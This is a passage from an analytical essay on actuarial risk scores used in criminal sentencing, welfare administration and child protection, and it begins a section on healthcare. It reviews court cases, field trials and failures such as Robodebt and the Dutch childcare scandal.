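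This argument from precedent is weak because it shows only that such forecasts are common. The Pennsylvania parole interviewers described earlier also made forecasts every day, and theirs were almost useless. The decisions also differ in whether a mistake can be corrected, since a judge who wrongly refuses bail can release the defendant later, but nobody can reverse an execution.

In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the reasoning to expert witnesses. Two psychiatrists had testified that Thomas Barefoot would be violent again. Neither had examined him, and they were answering a hypothetical question about a man like him. According to *Their Futures So Full of Dread* (2024), one witness put the chance that he would commit more crimes at "100%". The American Psychiatric Association supported Barefoot's claim that psychiatrists could not make such predictions reliably.

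The Court replied that excluding the testimony would be like trying to "disinvent the wheel". It reasoned that if jurors could predict dangerousness without help, psychiatrists surely knew enough to assist them. It added that excluding psychiatrists would cast doubt on other decisions that used their forecasts, such as confining mental patients. The Court knew of evidence that these forecasts were wrong two times out of three, but it trusted defense lawyers to expose bad ones through cross-examination and rival experts. Barefoot had called no expert at his trial, and Texas law provided $500 for a poor defendant's investigation and expert testimony.

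In his dissent in *Barefoot v. Estelle*, Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that one might accept psychiatric testimony about future dangerousness in a routine lawsuit over money, but not when a life was at stake. He objected to extending the testimony from one use to the other, and the majority's only real answer was that courts had already done so.

A forecast that is wrong two times out of three can still be informative. If one offender in ten becomes violent, a psychiatrist who picks out a group with a rate of one in three has done better than chance, though the group still contains two false positives for every correct forecast. *Jurek* and *Barefoot* both approved clinical judgment, so they support the claim that sentencing involves forecasting, but not the use of a formula. The psychiatrists' error rate later became an argument for using formulas.

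### Scores as supplementary evidence

In the Indiana Supreme Court's *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the risk forecast came from the LSI-R, a checklist that covers criminal history, work, family, friends, drug use and attitudes. Malenchik had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. The probation department scored him at 41, in the "High Risk/Needs" category. The trial judge mentioned the score twice and sentenced him to six years, two of them suspended. The transcript had so little punctuation that the Supreme Court could not tell whether the judge had based the estimate of Malenchik's risk on the score.

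The Supreme Court upheld the sentence and encouraged judges to use such scores. A judge may consider a score when deciding whether to suspend part of a sentence, which treatment to order or how to arrange probation. A judge may not treat the score as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance or use it to determine the total length of the sentence. In a companion case summarized by the Indiana Office of Court Services (2010), the court found nothing wrong with a judge's decision to disregard a score.

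The Indiana court based these limits partly on the LSI-R manual, which says the checklist "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty". But the limits are hard to apply. If a low score persuades a judge to suspend two years of a six-year sentence, the total is still six years, but the person spends less time in prison. The score also rests partly on opinion, because for many items a probation officer has to rate how much "need for improvement" the person shows. That leaves room for the kind of judgment Burgess's researchers made when they called a man a ne'er-do-well.

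Malenchik objected that the checklist counted family trouble and poverty against him. The court answered that state law already required probation officers to report on a defendant's family and economic status. It also noted that Indiana probation departments had been using risk assessments for fifteen years. An existing practice again helped to justify a new one, although telling a judge that a defendant is poor is different from adding points to the defendant's risk score for being poor.

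Six years later, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) relied on the Indiana ruling. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS, the commercial program in the experiment described earlier, rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The report containing the scores included a warning not to use them to decide the severity of a sentence or whether to imprison someone. The judge nevertheless cited them, along with the crime and Loomis's record, in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

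The comparison with insurance came up in the case, but the defense was the side that made it. Loomis's expert witness likened COMPAS to the way insurers identify risk among groups of drivers, and he argued that a tool of this kind should not decide whether someone goes to prison. The court accepted his description and still allowed the scores, for three purposes:

- diverting low-risk offenders from prison
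- assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community
- setting the terms of probation and supervision

The score may not determine whether a person goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely. Judges must explain what else supports the sentence. The court also required every score to come with a written warning telling judges that the company keeps its method secret, that scores describe groups, that some studies had raised questions about racial disparities, that nobody had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin, and that it was not designed for sentencing.

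A judge who reads these warnings knows to be careful but not how much less weight to give a score. A lender, by contrast, must validate its formula before counting an applicant's age. Loomis could check the 21 answers about his criminal history that accompanied his score, but neither he nor the court could see how the company weighted them. European law now entitles a customer who is refused a €10 phone contract to a better explanation than Loomis received.

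The court also adopted the insurer's method without the limits that insurance law often places on the use of sex. COMPAS considers a defendant's sex, and the court held that this was acceptable because it "promotes accuracy". The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in the Los Angeles pension case, even though nobody disputed that women lived longer. Loomis had not claimed a violation of equal protection, so the Wisconsin court did not decide that question.

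The warning about race followed a dispute over COMPAS's errors. In 2016 ProPublica found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had not reoffended, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, COMPAS's maker, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true. Suppose that in two groups of 1,000 people, 60 percent of those rated high-risk reoffend and 20 percent of the others do. If the tool rates 500 people in the first group and 250 in the second as high-risk, it wrongly flags 33 percent of the first group's non-reoffenders but only 14 percent of the second's. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, explain that no imperfect tool can equalize both the error rates and the meaning of its scores when the groups reoffend at different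 rates. A court therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters more, and ask whether the recorded rates differ partly because police arrest one group more readily.

### From supervision to the length of a sentence

In 2017 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved a revision of the sentencing part of its Model Penal Code, a model for state legislatures that has no legal force until they adopt it. As *Punishing Risk* explains, section 6B.09 directs state sentencing commissions to develop actuarial instruments and build them into their guidelines. Judges could give "unusually low-risk" offenders a shorter prison term or none, even where the law would otherwise require prison. The official commentary would also allow a high score to support a more severe punishment, although the drafters stressed that they were not encouraging this.

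The drafters had an example in Virginia, where judges statewide have received risk scores since 2002 for people convicted of certain nonviolent felonies whom the state's guidelines would otherwise send to prison. Judges can use the scores to divert those at low risk. Virginia has also used scores since 2001 to raise the recommended sentencing range for some sex offenders. Kansas later tied the maximum term for some juveniles to their scores, allowing up to 18 months for those at high risk and up to 15 for the rest. Within a few decades, American officials had moved from using scores to decide when to release prisoners to using them to decide how long a sentence could be.

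In *Punishing Risk*, law professor Erin Collins calls the use of risk scores in sentencing "off-label", by analogy with prescribing a drug for a condition it isn't approved to treat. Most of the tools used at sentencing came from prison and probation agencies, which wanted to know whom to help and how. Research had suggested that intensive programs reduced reoffending by 19 percent among high-risk offenders but increased it by 4 percent among low-risk ones. An agency could therefore use a high score as a reason to spend more on someone.

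Using risk scores in sentencing changes what a high score leads to. A probation officer who learns that an offender is unemployed and has a drug problem can arrange job training and treatment, but a judge may treat the same facts as reasons for prison. Collins points out that designers of the first modern parole tools in the 1970s deliberately left out race and gender, and later dropped employment and education. The designers of later tools included a wider range of facts, partly because some of those facts showed what kind of help a person needed. Courts then adopted the scores based on those facts.

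The outcome the tools predict is also a poor match for the sentencing decision. Many count any new arrest, so a high score may mean that someone is likely to be caught with drugs or shoplifting rather than to hurt anyone. Most also leave out the crime being sentenced because its seriousness does not help predict reoffending, though a judge can hardly ignore it when choosing a punishment.

Defenders of the scores reply that judges already predict who will reoffend, but less openly. The Model Penal Code's commentary makes this point, and supporters often cite *Jurek* for it. It is a serious reply, since a judge who never sees a score still reads the defendant's record and judges how dangerous the defendant is, and no lawyer can check how much weight the judge gave each factor. A published formula would at least give the defense something to dispute. But this advantage depends on publication,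 and Northpointe did not publish the weights in COMPAS.

The reply also assumes that a score only refines a forecast the judge would have made anyway. The case of Paul Zilly, who pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to stealing a lawnmower, suggests otherwise. The prosecutor had recommended a year in jail. After seeing Zilly's COMPAS scores, the judge called them "about as bad as it could be" and imposed two years in prison. The judge later cut this to 18 months and admitted that he would probably have chosen that term without the scores. The scores had therefore added about six months to the original sentence, even though the judge already had access to Zilly's record.

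Better design could answer part of Collins's objection. Virginia built its own sentencing tool and in 2013 stopped counting marital status and employment. A legislature could also require a tool to predict only serious violence. Redesign would not answer her deeper objection, that a high score justifies prison mainly as a way to keep someone away from the public. Supporters had instead promised that the scores would help rehabilitate people.

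### Must a sentence be individual?

In 2014 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, told a meeting of defense lawyers that risk scores could undermine individual justice. He was especially worried about scores that counted education, economic background or neighborhood, because they could add to already unjust disparities. The law professor Sonja Starr made a fuller case the same year in an article on "the scientific rationalization of discrimination". She argued that judges should not punish people more heavily for being poor or male, and pointed out that if a tool counts sex, a man will always score higher than an otherwise identical woman.

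Courts have disagreed about what makes a sentence individualized. An Indiana appeals court thought that a standard scoring model undercut the judge's duty to fit the sentence to the person. The state's Supreme Court thought that a score helps the judge do this by providing more information about the person. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court tried to accommodate both views by allowing scores but warning that they identify high-risk groups, "not a particular high-risk individual".

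In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that supposedly individual judgments are generalizations too. A judge who thinks a defendant with four probation violations will commit a fifth is relying on how such people usually behave. Even remorse matters to a forecast only if remorseful people tend to reoffend less. So an objection to any forecast based on other people's conduct applies to the judge's forecast as well as the formula's.

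Meehl and his co-authors rejected the related claim that a group rate is irrelevant to a single case. They imagined someone who has to play Russian roulette once and can choose between a gun with one bullet and a gun with five. The choice is not arbitrary, even though the player will fire only once. Likewise, the reoffending rate among people with identical records is the best estimate for any one of them until somebody learns more about that person. The Wisconsin court's warning is sound as a reminder to judges that the score leaves things out and that some people with high scores will not reoffend, but it is misleading if it suggests that the score has no bearing on the individual.

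Neither reply settles whether a judge may act on the estimate. The roulette player uses the odds to protect himself, whereas the judge uses them to protect other people in ways that harm the defendant. Every forecast generalizes, but the law has never treated all generalizations as equally acceptable, as the disputes over race, sex and credit scores in insurance showed. Holder and Starr objected mostly to particular traits, many of which a tool can omit. *Punishing Risk* cites a California instrument in which 20 of the 22 factors concern past crimes and the other two are gender and age.

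Using a record of past crimes is easier to defend because the defendant committed them, or was at least convicted of them. But a judge who adds time for risk is still punishing the defendant for more than the present offense. Both replies therefore refute the claim that statistics cannot apply to individuals, but not the claim that individuals should not be imprisoned for traits they did not choose or crimes they have not committed. The second objection also applies to clinical forecasts of dangerousness.

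### What judges did with the scores

All of these arguments depend on scores changing sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, of the University of Leuven, reviewed the evidence in March 2026. They found that the tools have real predictive power, but introducing them had "at most modest effects" on decisions before trial and at sentencing.

In a review of nine sentencing tools, studies of more than 500 people found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Few studies had checked calibration, meaning whether, for example, about 30 of every 100 people with a 30 percent score do reoffend. This gap matters for anyone who cites insurance as the model, because insurers routinely check their expected claims against the actual ones.

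Virginia offers the best evidence on sentencing itself. In the year to mid-2014, the state's tool recommended an alternative to prison for 47.5 percent of the nonviolent offenders it assessed, and judges gave an alternative to almost 38 percent of the people recommended for one. That is about 18 of every 100 people assessed, some of whom went to a local jail, which counted as an alternative.

The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac compared sentences in Virginia before and after the state introduced risk scores. In response to the scores, judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The scores' influence also weakened over time, contrary to the expectations of critics who feared that judges would follow them blindly.

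Judges used their discretion to be more lenient than the tool with young defendants, even though youth predicts reoffending. They probably did so because courts have long regarded young people as less to blame. These decisions would count as mistakes if they were scored only as forecasts. But judges also gave Black defendants longer sentences than the recommendations implied, which may reflect bias and is much harder to excuse.

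Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's advice on diversion. In the simulation, fewer people went to prison, sentences were shorter and reoffending rose slightly. They had to assume that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same scores. If judges had noticed dangers that the scores missed, reoffending would have risen more than it did in the simulation.

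The first randomized field trial, by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, avoided some of these problems. In Dane County, Wisconsin, it tested the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor score that judges use when deciding on release before trial. Judges received the score and a recommendation in only a random half of the 1,891 cases, and they followed the recommendation about 70 percent of the time. But the two groups of cases showed no significant difference in how often judges were too harsh or too lenient, as measured by later offending. This held for men and women and across races.

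The trial is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. Each of the main outcomes occurred for about 30 percent of the defendants, so with two equal groups, chance could easily produce a gap of four percentage points. The study also tested one score in one county, for pretrial decisions, where retribution is not supposed to matter. Retribution can matter at sentencing, so a sentencing judge has more reasons to set a forecast aside.

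Ben-Michael and colleagues used data from the same trial to compare the score's recommendations with the decisions of judges who had not seen them. The recommendations had a higher false positive rate, and following them would have led to unnecessary cash bail in more cases. This is an exception to the general finding that formulas usually do at least as well as experts, though the recommendations depend on the thresholds officials set as well as on the scores themselves.

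Other evidence suggests that a better formula could greatly improve bail decisions. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent nearly as often as those with a risk of 48 percent. In their simulations, a machine-learning model could have cut missed court dates and other failures by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people without more failures. These gains depend on letting the model make the decisions, which no court has agreed to do.

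A second bail study, by Victoria Angelova and colleagues, found that a minority of 62 judges predicted misconduct better than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, apparently because they considered details of the alleged violence that it left out. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which hardly predicted misconduct. A court cannot easily limit discretion to the judges who use it well.

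Insurance is an imperfect precedent for risk scores in sentencing. A car insurer applies its formula mechanically, so any gain in accuracy affects the price. Courts have accepted risk scores only on the condition that judges remain free to ignore them, and judges often do. If legislators made the scores binding, sentencing might benefit more from the formula's expected accuracy, but they would remove the condition on which the Indiana and Wisconsin courts approved its use.

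### The rules in 2026

The United States has no national rule on risk scores in sentencing. The Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, so states still set their own conditions. By 2018 more than twenty jurisdictions used scores at sentencing, and most gave them to judges without saying what they were for. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most criminal justice tools still use older statistical methods. The only tool they could identify that used advanced machine learning belonged to Pennsylvania's parole board.

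In England and Wales, probation officers use reconviction scores alongside their own assessment of the offender when they write reports for judges. A judge considering an extended sentence for certain violent or sexual crimes must decide whether the offender poses a significant risk of serious harm to the public. The judge takes the score into account in that decision but is not bound by it.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It allows law enforcement agencies to use other systems to assess the risk of reoffending, but classes them as high-risk and requires testing and human oversight. However, the act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a simple points checklist, like those many courts and probation services use, may not be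 covered even if it influences a sentence just as much.

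## Welfare: benefit costs, child protection and fraud

Welfare agencies have borrowed several methods from insurance. New Zealand's government adopted an insurer's way of valuing future claims, child protection agencies adopted risk scores, and benefit offices adopted the practice of flagging suspicious claims for review. The New Zealand valuation is closest to what insurers do well because it forecasts a total cost, whereas a child protection score or a fraud flag leads to a decision about one family or claimant.

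### New Zealand's benefit liability

In 2010 New Zealand's cabinet set up an outside panel, the Welfare Working Group, to find ways to reduce long-term dependence on benefits. It asked the panel to consider any lessons from the insurance industry and from ACC, the state's accident insurer. The panel recommended that the government manage welfare by regularly estimating its "forward liability". In *Actuarial Advice of Feasibility*, the actuary Alan Greenfield (2011) told officials that this was feasible and recommended "the same approach as is adopted in the insurance sector".

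An accident insurer has to estimate what it will eventually pay people who are already injured, so that it can hold enough money. Its liability begins with an accident, and a contract defines the payments. Greenfield, McGuire and Miller, in *Actuarial valuation of the Benefit System for Working-age Adults*, acknowledged that welfare has no such starting point. There was no accepted rule for when a government becomes liable for a person's future benefits, or whether it is still liable a year after the person finds work. The actuaries and officials therefore chose to define the liability as everything the state would spend on people who had received a working-age benefit in the past 12 months, until those people turned 65, including the cost of running the system.

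To see how such a figure arises, suppose a benefit pays $15,000 a year, and a claimant has an 80 percent chance of receiving it next year, 60 percent the year after and 40 percent in the third year. The expected payments are $12,000, $9,000 and $6,000. Money due later counts for less, because the government could earn interest on it in the meantime. At 5 percent interest, the claimant's liability over the three years is

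12,000 / 1.05 + 9,000 / 1.05² + 6,000 / 1.05³ ≈ $24,800

The actuaries made this kind of calculation for all current claimants over their remaining working lives, allowing for inflation and for moves between benefits. The total at June 2011 was NZ$78.1 billion.

Pooling makes this total easier to predict than any one claimant's future, but it is still harder to predict than an insurer's fire losses because a recession puts many people out of work at once. The government also did not need to hold the money in reserve. Officials wanted the valuation mainly to show where spending on job support would save the most later.

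The breakdown mattered more than the total for that purpose. Unemployment benefit accounted for NZ$4.0 billion, compared with NZ$17.8 billion for sole parents and NZ$19.1 billion for the invalid's benefit. Claimants under 18 had the highest average liability of any age group. The government had already set a target of cutting the number of long-term jobseekers by 30 percent, but jobseekers who had been on benefits for over a year accounted for only 14 percent of the liability for the main benefits.

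When the social development minister, Paula Bennett (2012), announced the figure in *Investment approach refocuses entire welfare system*, she promised to invest support where it would make the biggest difference. The Ministry of Social Development moved staff time toward groups with high liabilities. The Office of the Auditor-General's *The Ministry's new service delivery model for Work and Income* reports that the people selected for more intensive, work-focused case management included 18,000 sole parents whose youngest child was three or four, and 4,000 with a child of two or under.

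The Ministry of Social Development also used the liability to justify its Youth Service. The ministry's *Youth Service Evaluation Snapshot* put the average liability at NZ$109,000 for people who had entered the system early and NZ$185,000 for those among them on the Youth Payment. The service offered education, training and budgeting courses, but it also controlled how young people spent their benefits. *Youth Service and Money Management in New Zealand* (Humpage, 2019) describes how most of the benefit went directly to landlords and utilities. Claimants got up to NZ$50 in cash, and the rest went on a card that worked only in certain shops and could not be used for alcohol or cigarettes.

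None of this changed who was entitled to a benefit, as the Ministry of Social Development's *Frequently Asked Questions* stressed. A claimant with a bad forecast usually got more attention rather than less money, which is an important difference from sentencing. The same document announced a target of cutting the long-term liability, then NZ$69 billion, by NZ$13 billion.

### Counting only the cost

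The trade union economist Bill Rosenberg (2015), in *The 'Investment Approach' is Not an Investment Approach*, objected that the ministry counted only costs to the government. The liability falls by the same amount whether someone leaves a benefit for a good job or becomes homeless. In 2014, only 45.6 percent of benefit cancellations were recorded as due to finding work. Even if every exit that might have involved a job did, about 40 percent of the people leaving were not in work immediately afterward.

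The New Zealand Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, thought the liability was still a good proxy, because the services aimed to get people into work and people in work tend to be better off. But it warned against relying on the measure slavishly, since early deaths from obesity would also reduce the liability. Greenfield had given a similar warning in 2011. He expected cutting eligibility without helping people into jobs to increase homelessness and health care and justice costs.

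Rosenberg also thought the measure sent help to the wrong people. Ministry staff reported that they had moved spending away from short-term jobseekers, who had low liabilities. He imagined a skilled printer who loses her job as newspapers decline. Her liability is low because she will eventually find other work, but retraining could determine whether she gets a good job or a poor one. A forecast of who will cost the most does not identify who will benefit most from help. An agency needs to know that when deciding whom to help, although an insurer can set a premium without it.

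The early results did not settle the dispute. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Measuring early results and learning from them* notes that, after a pilot, the ministry assigned more sole parents to work-focused case managers. The ministry recognized that less time on a benefit might not mean more employment, and that it had not checked whether the extra help disadvantaged other clients.

From 2017 actuaries at the Ministry of Social Development developed a broader Social Outcomes Model, which draws on data from many agencies. The ministry's *Future years on benefit* (2024) says that using the model in its advice now takes priority over publishing the actuaries' full report. Asked in 2026 about the shift away from actuarial reporting, the ministry replied that the reports had changed in content and presentation but had not stopped (*Official Information Act request*, 2026).

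Ministers still use the forecasts. In the National Party's *Getting more Kiwis into jobs* (2025), the minister Louise Upston cited an estimate that people under 25 on Jobseeker Support would spend 18 or more years on a benefit, 49 percent longer than in 2017. She told the ministry to target its work more closely, particularly with young people. *Benefit System Report 2025* (Harrow and Walton, 2025) attributes the latest rise in such estimates partly to a worse economic forecast, so a longer expected stay does not reflect only the ministry's performance.

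Their report also gives Rosenberg's objection some support. Between the 2023/24 and 2024/25 models, the average time that people on a main benefit were expected to spend on one in future rose from 13.4 to 14.3 years, but the government's expected cost per person, measured as the average present value of their future payments, fell.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Child protection agencies in the United States receive reports about more than seven million children a year and can investigate only some of them, and they often choose badly. According to *Better Together?*, a child protection field experiment with the same title as the insurance paper mentioned earlier, most first-time confirmed victims in California between 2014 and 2019 had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

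In 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began giving its child welfare hotline staff a risk score to help them decide which reports to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates a score from 1 to 20 using the county's linked records, including earlier child welfare cases, public benefits, jail, juvenile probation and mental health treatment. The highest scores trigger a default recommendation to investigate, which a supervisor can override.

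The first version of the tool predicted whether the county would remove a child from home within two years if it investigated, and whether someone would report the child again if it did not. The designers later dropped the second target. Both outcomes are proxies for harm to the child, and both depend on what other people do. Officials and a court decide on removal, so a model trained on removals partly reproduces the agency's past practice. The records also cover poor families more fully, because the county has no record of drug treatment that a parent pays for privately. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued in her 2018 book *Automating Inequality* that the tool conflates being a poor parent with parenting badly.

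The designers' precedents came more from medicine than from insurance. The economist Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the team with the social work researcher Emily Putnam-Hornstein, had worked on models that predict which patients will return to hospital. She had then used New Zealand benefit records to predict which young children would suffer maltreatment. Her team compared that model's accuracy, an AUC of 0.76, with that of mammograms. The comparison is fair for ranking, but a mammogram looks for a disease that a biopsy can confirm or rule out, whereas a child protection score forecasts events that have not happened, and the family cannot decline the follow-up. New Zealand never put the model into use. In 2015 Anne Tolley, then social development minister, wrote that children were "not lab rats" when she stopped a study that would have scored newborns and watched what happened to them.

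In 2019 two Stanford researchers, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince, reported that the Allegheny tool had moderately increased the share of investigated children who turned out to need further help, without a large rise in investigations. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues calculated that if staff had always followed the score, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points, but it was 9 because staff used their own judgment. The county also discovered that a technical fault had miscalculated some inputs, so staff had seen wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even though they did not know about the fault.

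That is a point in favor of human discretion, but discretion also varies from person to person. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child abuse hotline, found that senior workers were far more likely than junior ones to send a report for investigation, even when the score and other features of the case were the same.

### Trials of child protection scores

Randomized trials give better evidence because agencies that adopt a score often change other things at the same time. *Better Together?* randomized whether staff could consult a score predicting removal for each of 4,681 reported families. Fewer children later went to hospital with injuries when staff could consult the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) followed 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score placed more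 of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and fewer children were reported again. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

More foster care for high-scoring children cannot show that the score was right, because a score that predicts removal can also lead to it. New reports may fall partly because children in foster care are no longer at home. Hospital injuries are a stronger test because they do not depend on the agency's view of the family.

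The effects look small across a larger area. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, compared 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting a risk tool reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by around 1 percent. The reduction was concentrated among children at relatively low risk and among Black and Hispanic children.

Caseworkers' conversations help explain why a score can change so little. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. For a random share of the reports, the team could look up a score that used 460 predictors to estimate the child's risk of removal within two years. The county told staff to discuss the report first and then take the score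 into account.

When the score matched their view, the caseworkers noted the agreement and moved on. When it didn't, they usually criticized it for giving too much weight to a family's history, or for leaving out a recent divorce or a counselor who was already helping. Some of this criticism was correct, because the score used no information from the new report. One team declined to investigate a child with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already looked into them. The researchers found only two decisions that a score had changed. In both cases, with scores of 16 and 20, the caseworkers decided to act on a report they had planned to drop.

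The teams also ignored scores in the middle of the scale, which one caseworker called "useless". They did this partly because they misread the scores. One team that was unsure about a report took a score of 8 as a sign of similar uncertainty, but children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal. Even those with a score of 20 had only a 35 percent chance. The screen displayed these percentages, but the caseworkers talked only about the score.

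The researchers found no significant link between scores and decisions to investigate, but the test was weak. Within its margin of error, a score ten points higher could go with anything from about a third to nearly twice the odds of an investigation. The transcripts are more convincing, though they come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them. The transcripts fit the Northampton result, where the effect was also concentrated among the highest-risk children. In practice, such a score seems to serve as an alert for extreme cases, a much smaller role than an insurer's rating table has.

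### Choosing whom to check for fraud

Insurers investigate suspicious claims, and benefit agencies have good reason to do the same. No agency can check every claim, and a score that helps it find more errors per check can spare honest claimants a visit. The harm from a mistaken flag depends on what the agency does next.

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance, and from 2013 it used a self-learning model to select applications for staff to check by hand. The model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and staff did not learn why it had selected an application. If the authority found even a small mistake, such as an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution, it could demand the whole year's allowance back, which could ruin a family. Parents who had received €10,000 and could not account for a few hundred might have to repay all of it. The authority refused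 many of them a payment plan because it had labeled them fraudsters.

An early official estimate put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000, and the state later recognized more than 40,000. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and offered each victim at least €30,000. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. But the model was only part of the cause. Many parents came under suspicion because investigators were pursuing their childcare agency, and the harsh repayment rule, which the courts upheld until 2019, turned small errors into large debts.

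Another Dutch system, SyRI, combined records on work, taxes, benefits, housing and debts to flag people who might be committing fraud. The authorities used it in poor neighborhoods. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind it for violating the right to private life. The state had kept the risk model secret, so the judges could not check how it worked or whether it discriminated. They accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but objected to the lack of safeguards.

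Amsterdam then tried to do better with Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications using 15 characteristics, excluding nationality and gender. The city tested the model for bias, brought in outside experts and consulted a council of welfare recipients, which opposed the project. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* described the results in 2025. The first version wrongly flagged people with a non-Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people. The designers corrected this by reweighting the training data, and the city ran a pilot on about 1,600 real applications. The bias then reappeared in the other direction, with the model wrongly flagging more Dutch people and more women. It also flagged more applicants than caseworkers had and was no better at finding those who needed investigating, and the city abandoned it.

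Smart Check is better evidence against prediction than the childcare scandal is, because Amsterdam had addressed the flaws usually blamed when such systems fail. Still, it was one model in one city, trained on a few thousand past investigations. The pilot also worked as intended, because the city had decided in advance what the model had to achieve, found that it fell short and stopped before relying on it.

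Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has gone further and been less open about it. Since 2021 it has used machine learning to score requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a classifier that assesses each request before payment and flags some for staff to review. An internal assessment, which *The Guardian* reported in December 2024, found that the model's results differed significantly by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, quotes the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, who thinks such tools will fail unless the government is open enough about them to earn the public's trust.

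The department's record with housing benefit shows why it should keep testing a model while it is in use. In a pilot, 64 percent of the claims the system rated high-risk were wrong. Over the next three years, the share fell to between 34 and 37 percent, according to figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained in 2024. About 200,000 people therefore had correct claims reviewed.

Reviews of this kind are becoming routine. PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) will keep reviewing Universal Credit claims until 2031 and will start reviewing Pension Credit claims. According to the Child Poverty Action Group's *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, the department expected to find errors in about 30 percent of the cases it reviewed, which means about 70 percent of the people reviewed would have done nothing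 wrong and been paid correctly. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson interviewed 22 claimants after their reviews for *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026), and they expect the scheme to reach millions.

CPAG notes that the department uses automation and data matching to pick cases for these reviews. To learn whether this helps, the department would have to compare the share of errors among the selected claims with the share among claims chosen at random, because the first figure means little by itself.

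### Robodebt and MiDAS

Two of the best-known failures of automated welfare involved hardly any prediction. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used a method that came to be known as Robodebt to find benefit claimants who had supposedly earned more than they reported. It divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Averaging the income this way made it look as if they had hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Unless the claimant could produce old payslips to disprove this, the Australian government demanded money back. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76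 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government repaid the money with A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with a system called MiDAS, introduced in October 2013. The software compared claims with employers' records and sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over weeks in which the worker had earned nothing. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used, and treated a missing reply as evidence of fraud. After an automated finding of fraud, the person had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, so $3,000 in disputed benefits led to a bill of $15,000 before interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

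About 40,000 people faced false accusations over two years. The state reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made without human involvement and found that about 93 percent were wrong. It refunded some $21 million and agreed in 2022 to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

These cases are weak evidence against actuarial judgment because people had written the rules that both systems applied. No one had fitted Robodebt's formula to records of actual overpayments, and a simple validation would have exposed its errors. The cases are much stronger evidence about what an agency needs before it acts on any automated result. In both places the agency treated a discrepancy as a debt, left the claimant to disprove it and collected the money before anyone had checked. Even a well-validated fraud score would do similar damage if an agency used it the same way. If the score were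 right about 37 percent of the people it flagged, like the British housing benefit system at its best, the agency would send false demands to the other 63 percent.

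## Healthcare: prognosis, cost and coverage

The comparison with insurance works best when doctors use actuarial judgment to choose treatments, as they have long done. A clinical prediction rule is a formula that calculates the probability of a disease or an outcome from a patient's symptoms, test results and medical history. Many of these rules estimate the risk of death, as a life insurer's table does. The comparison is weaker when hospitals and insurers use formulas to forecast what a patient will cost or to help decide what care to pay for.

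### A rule for pneumonia

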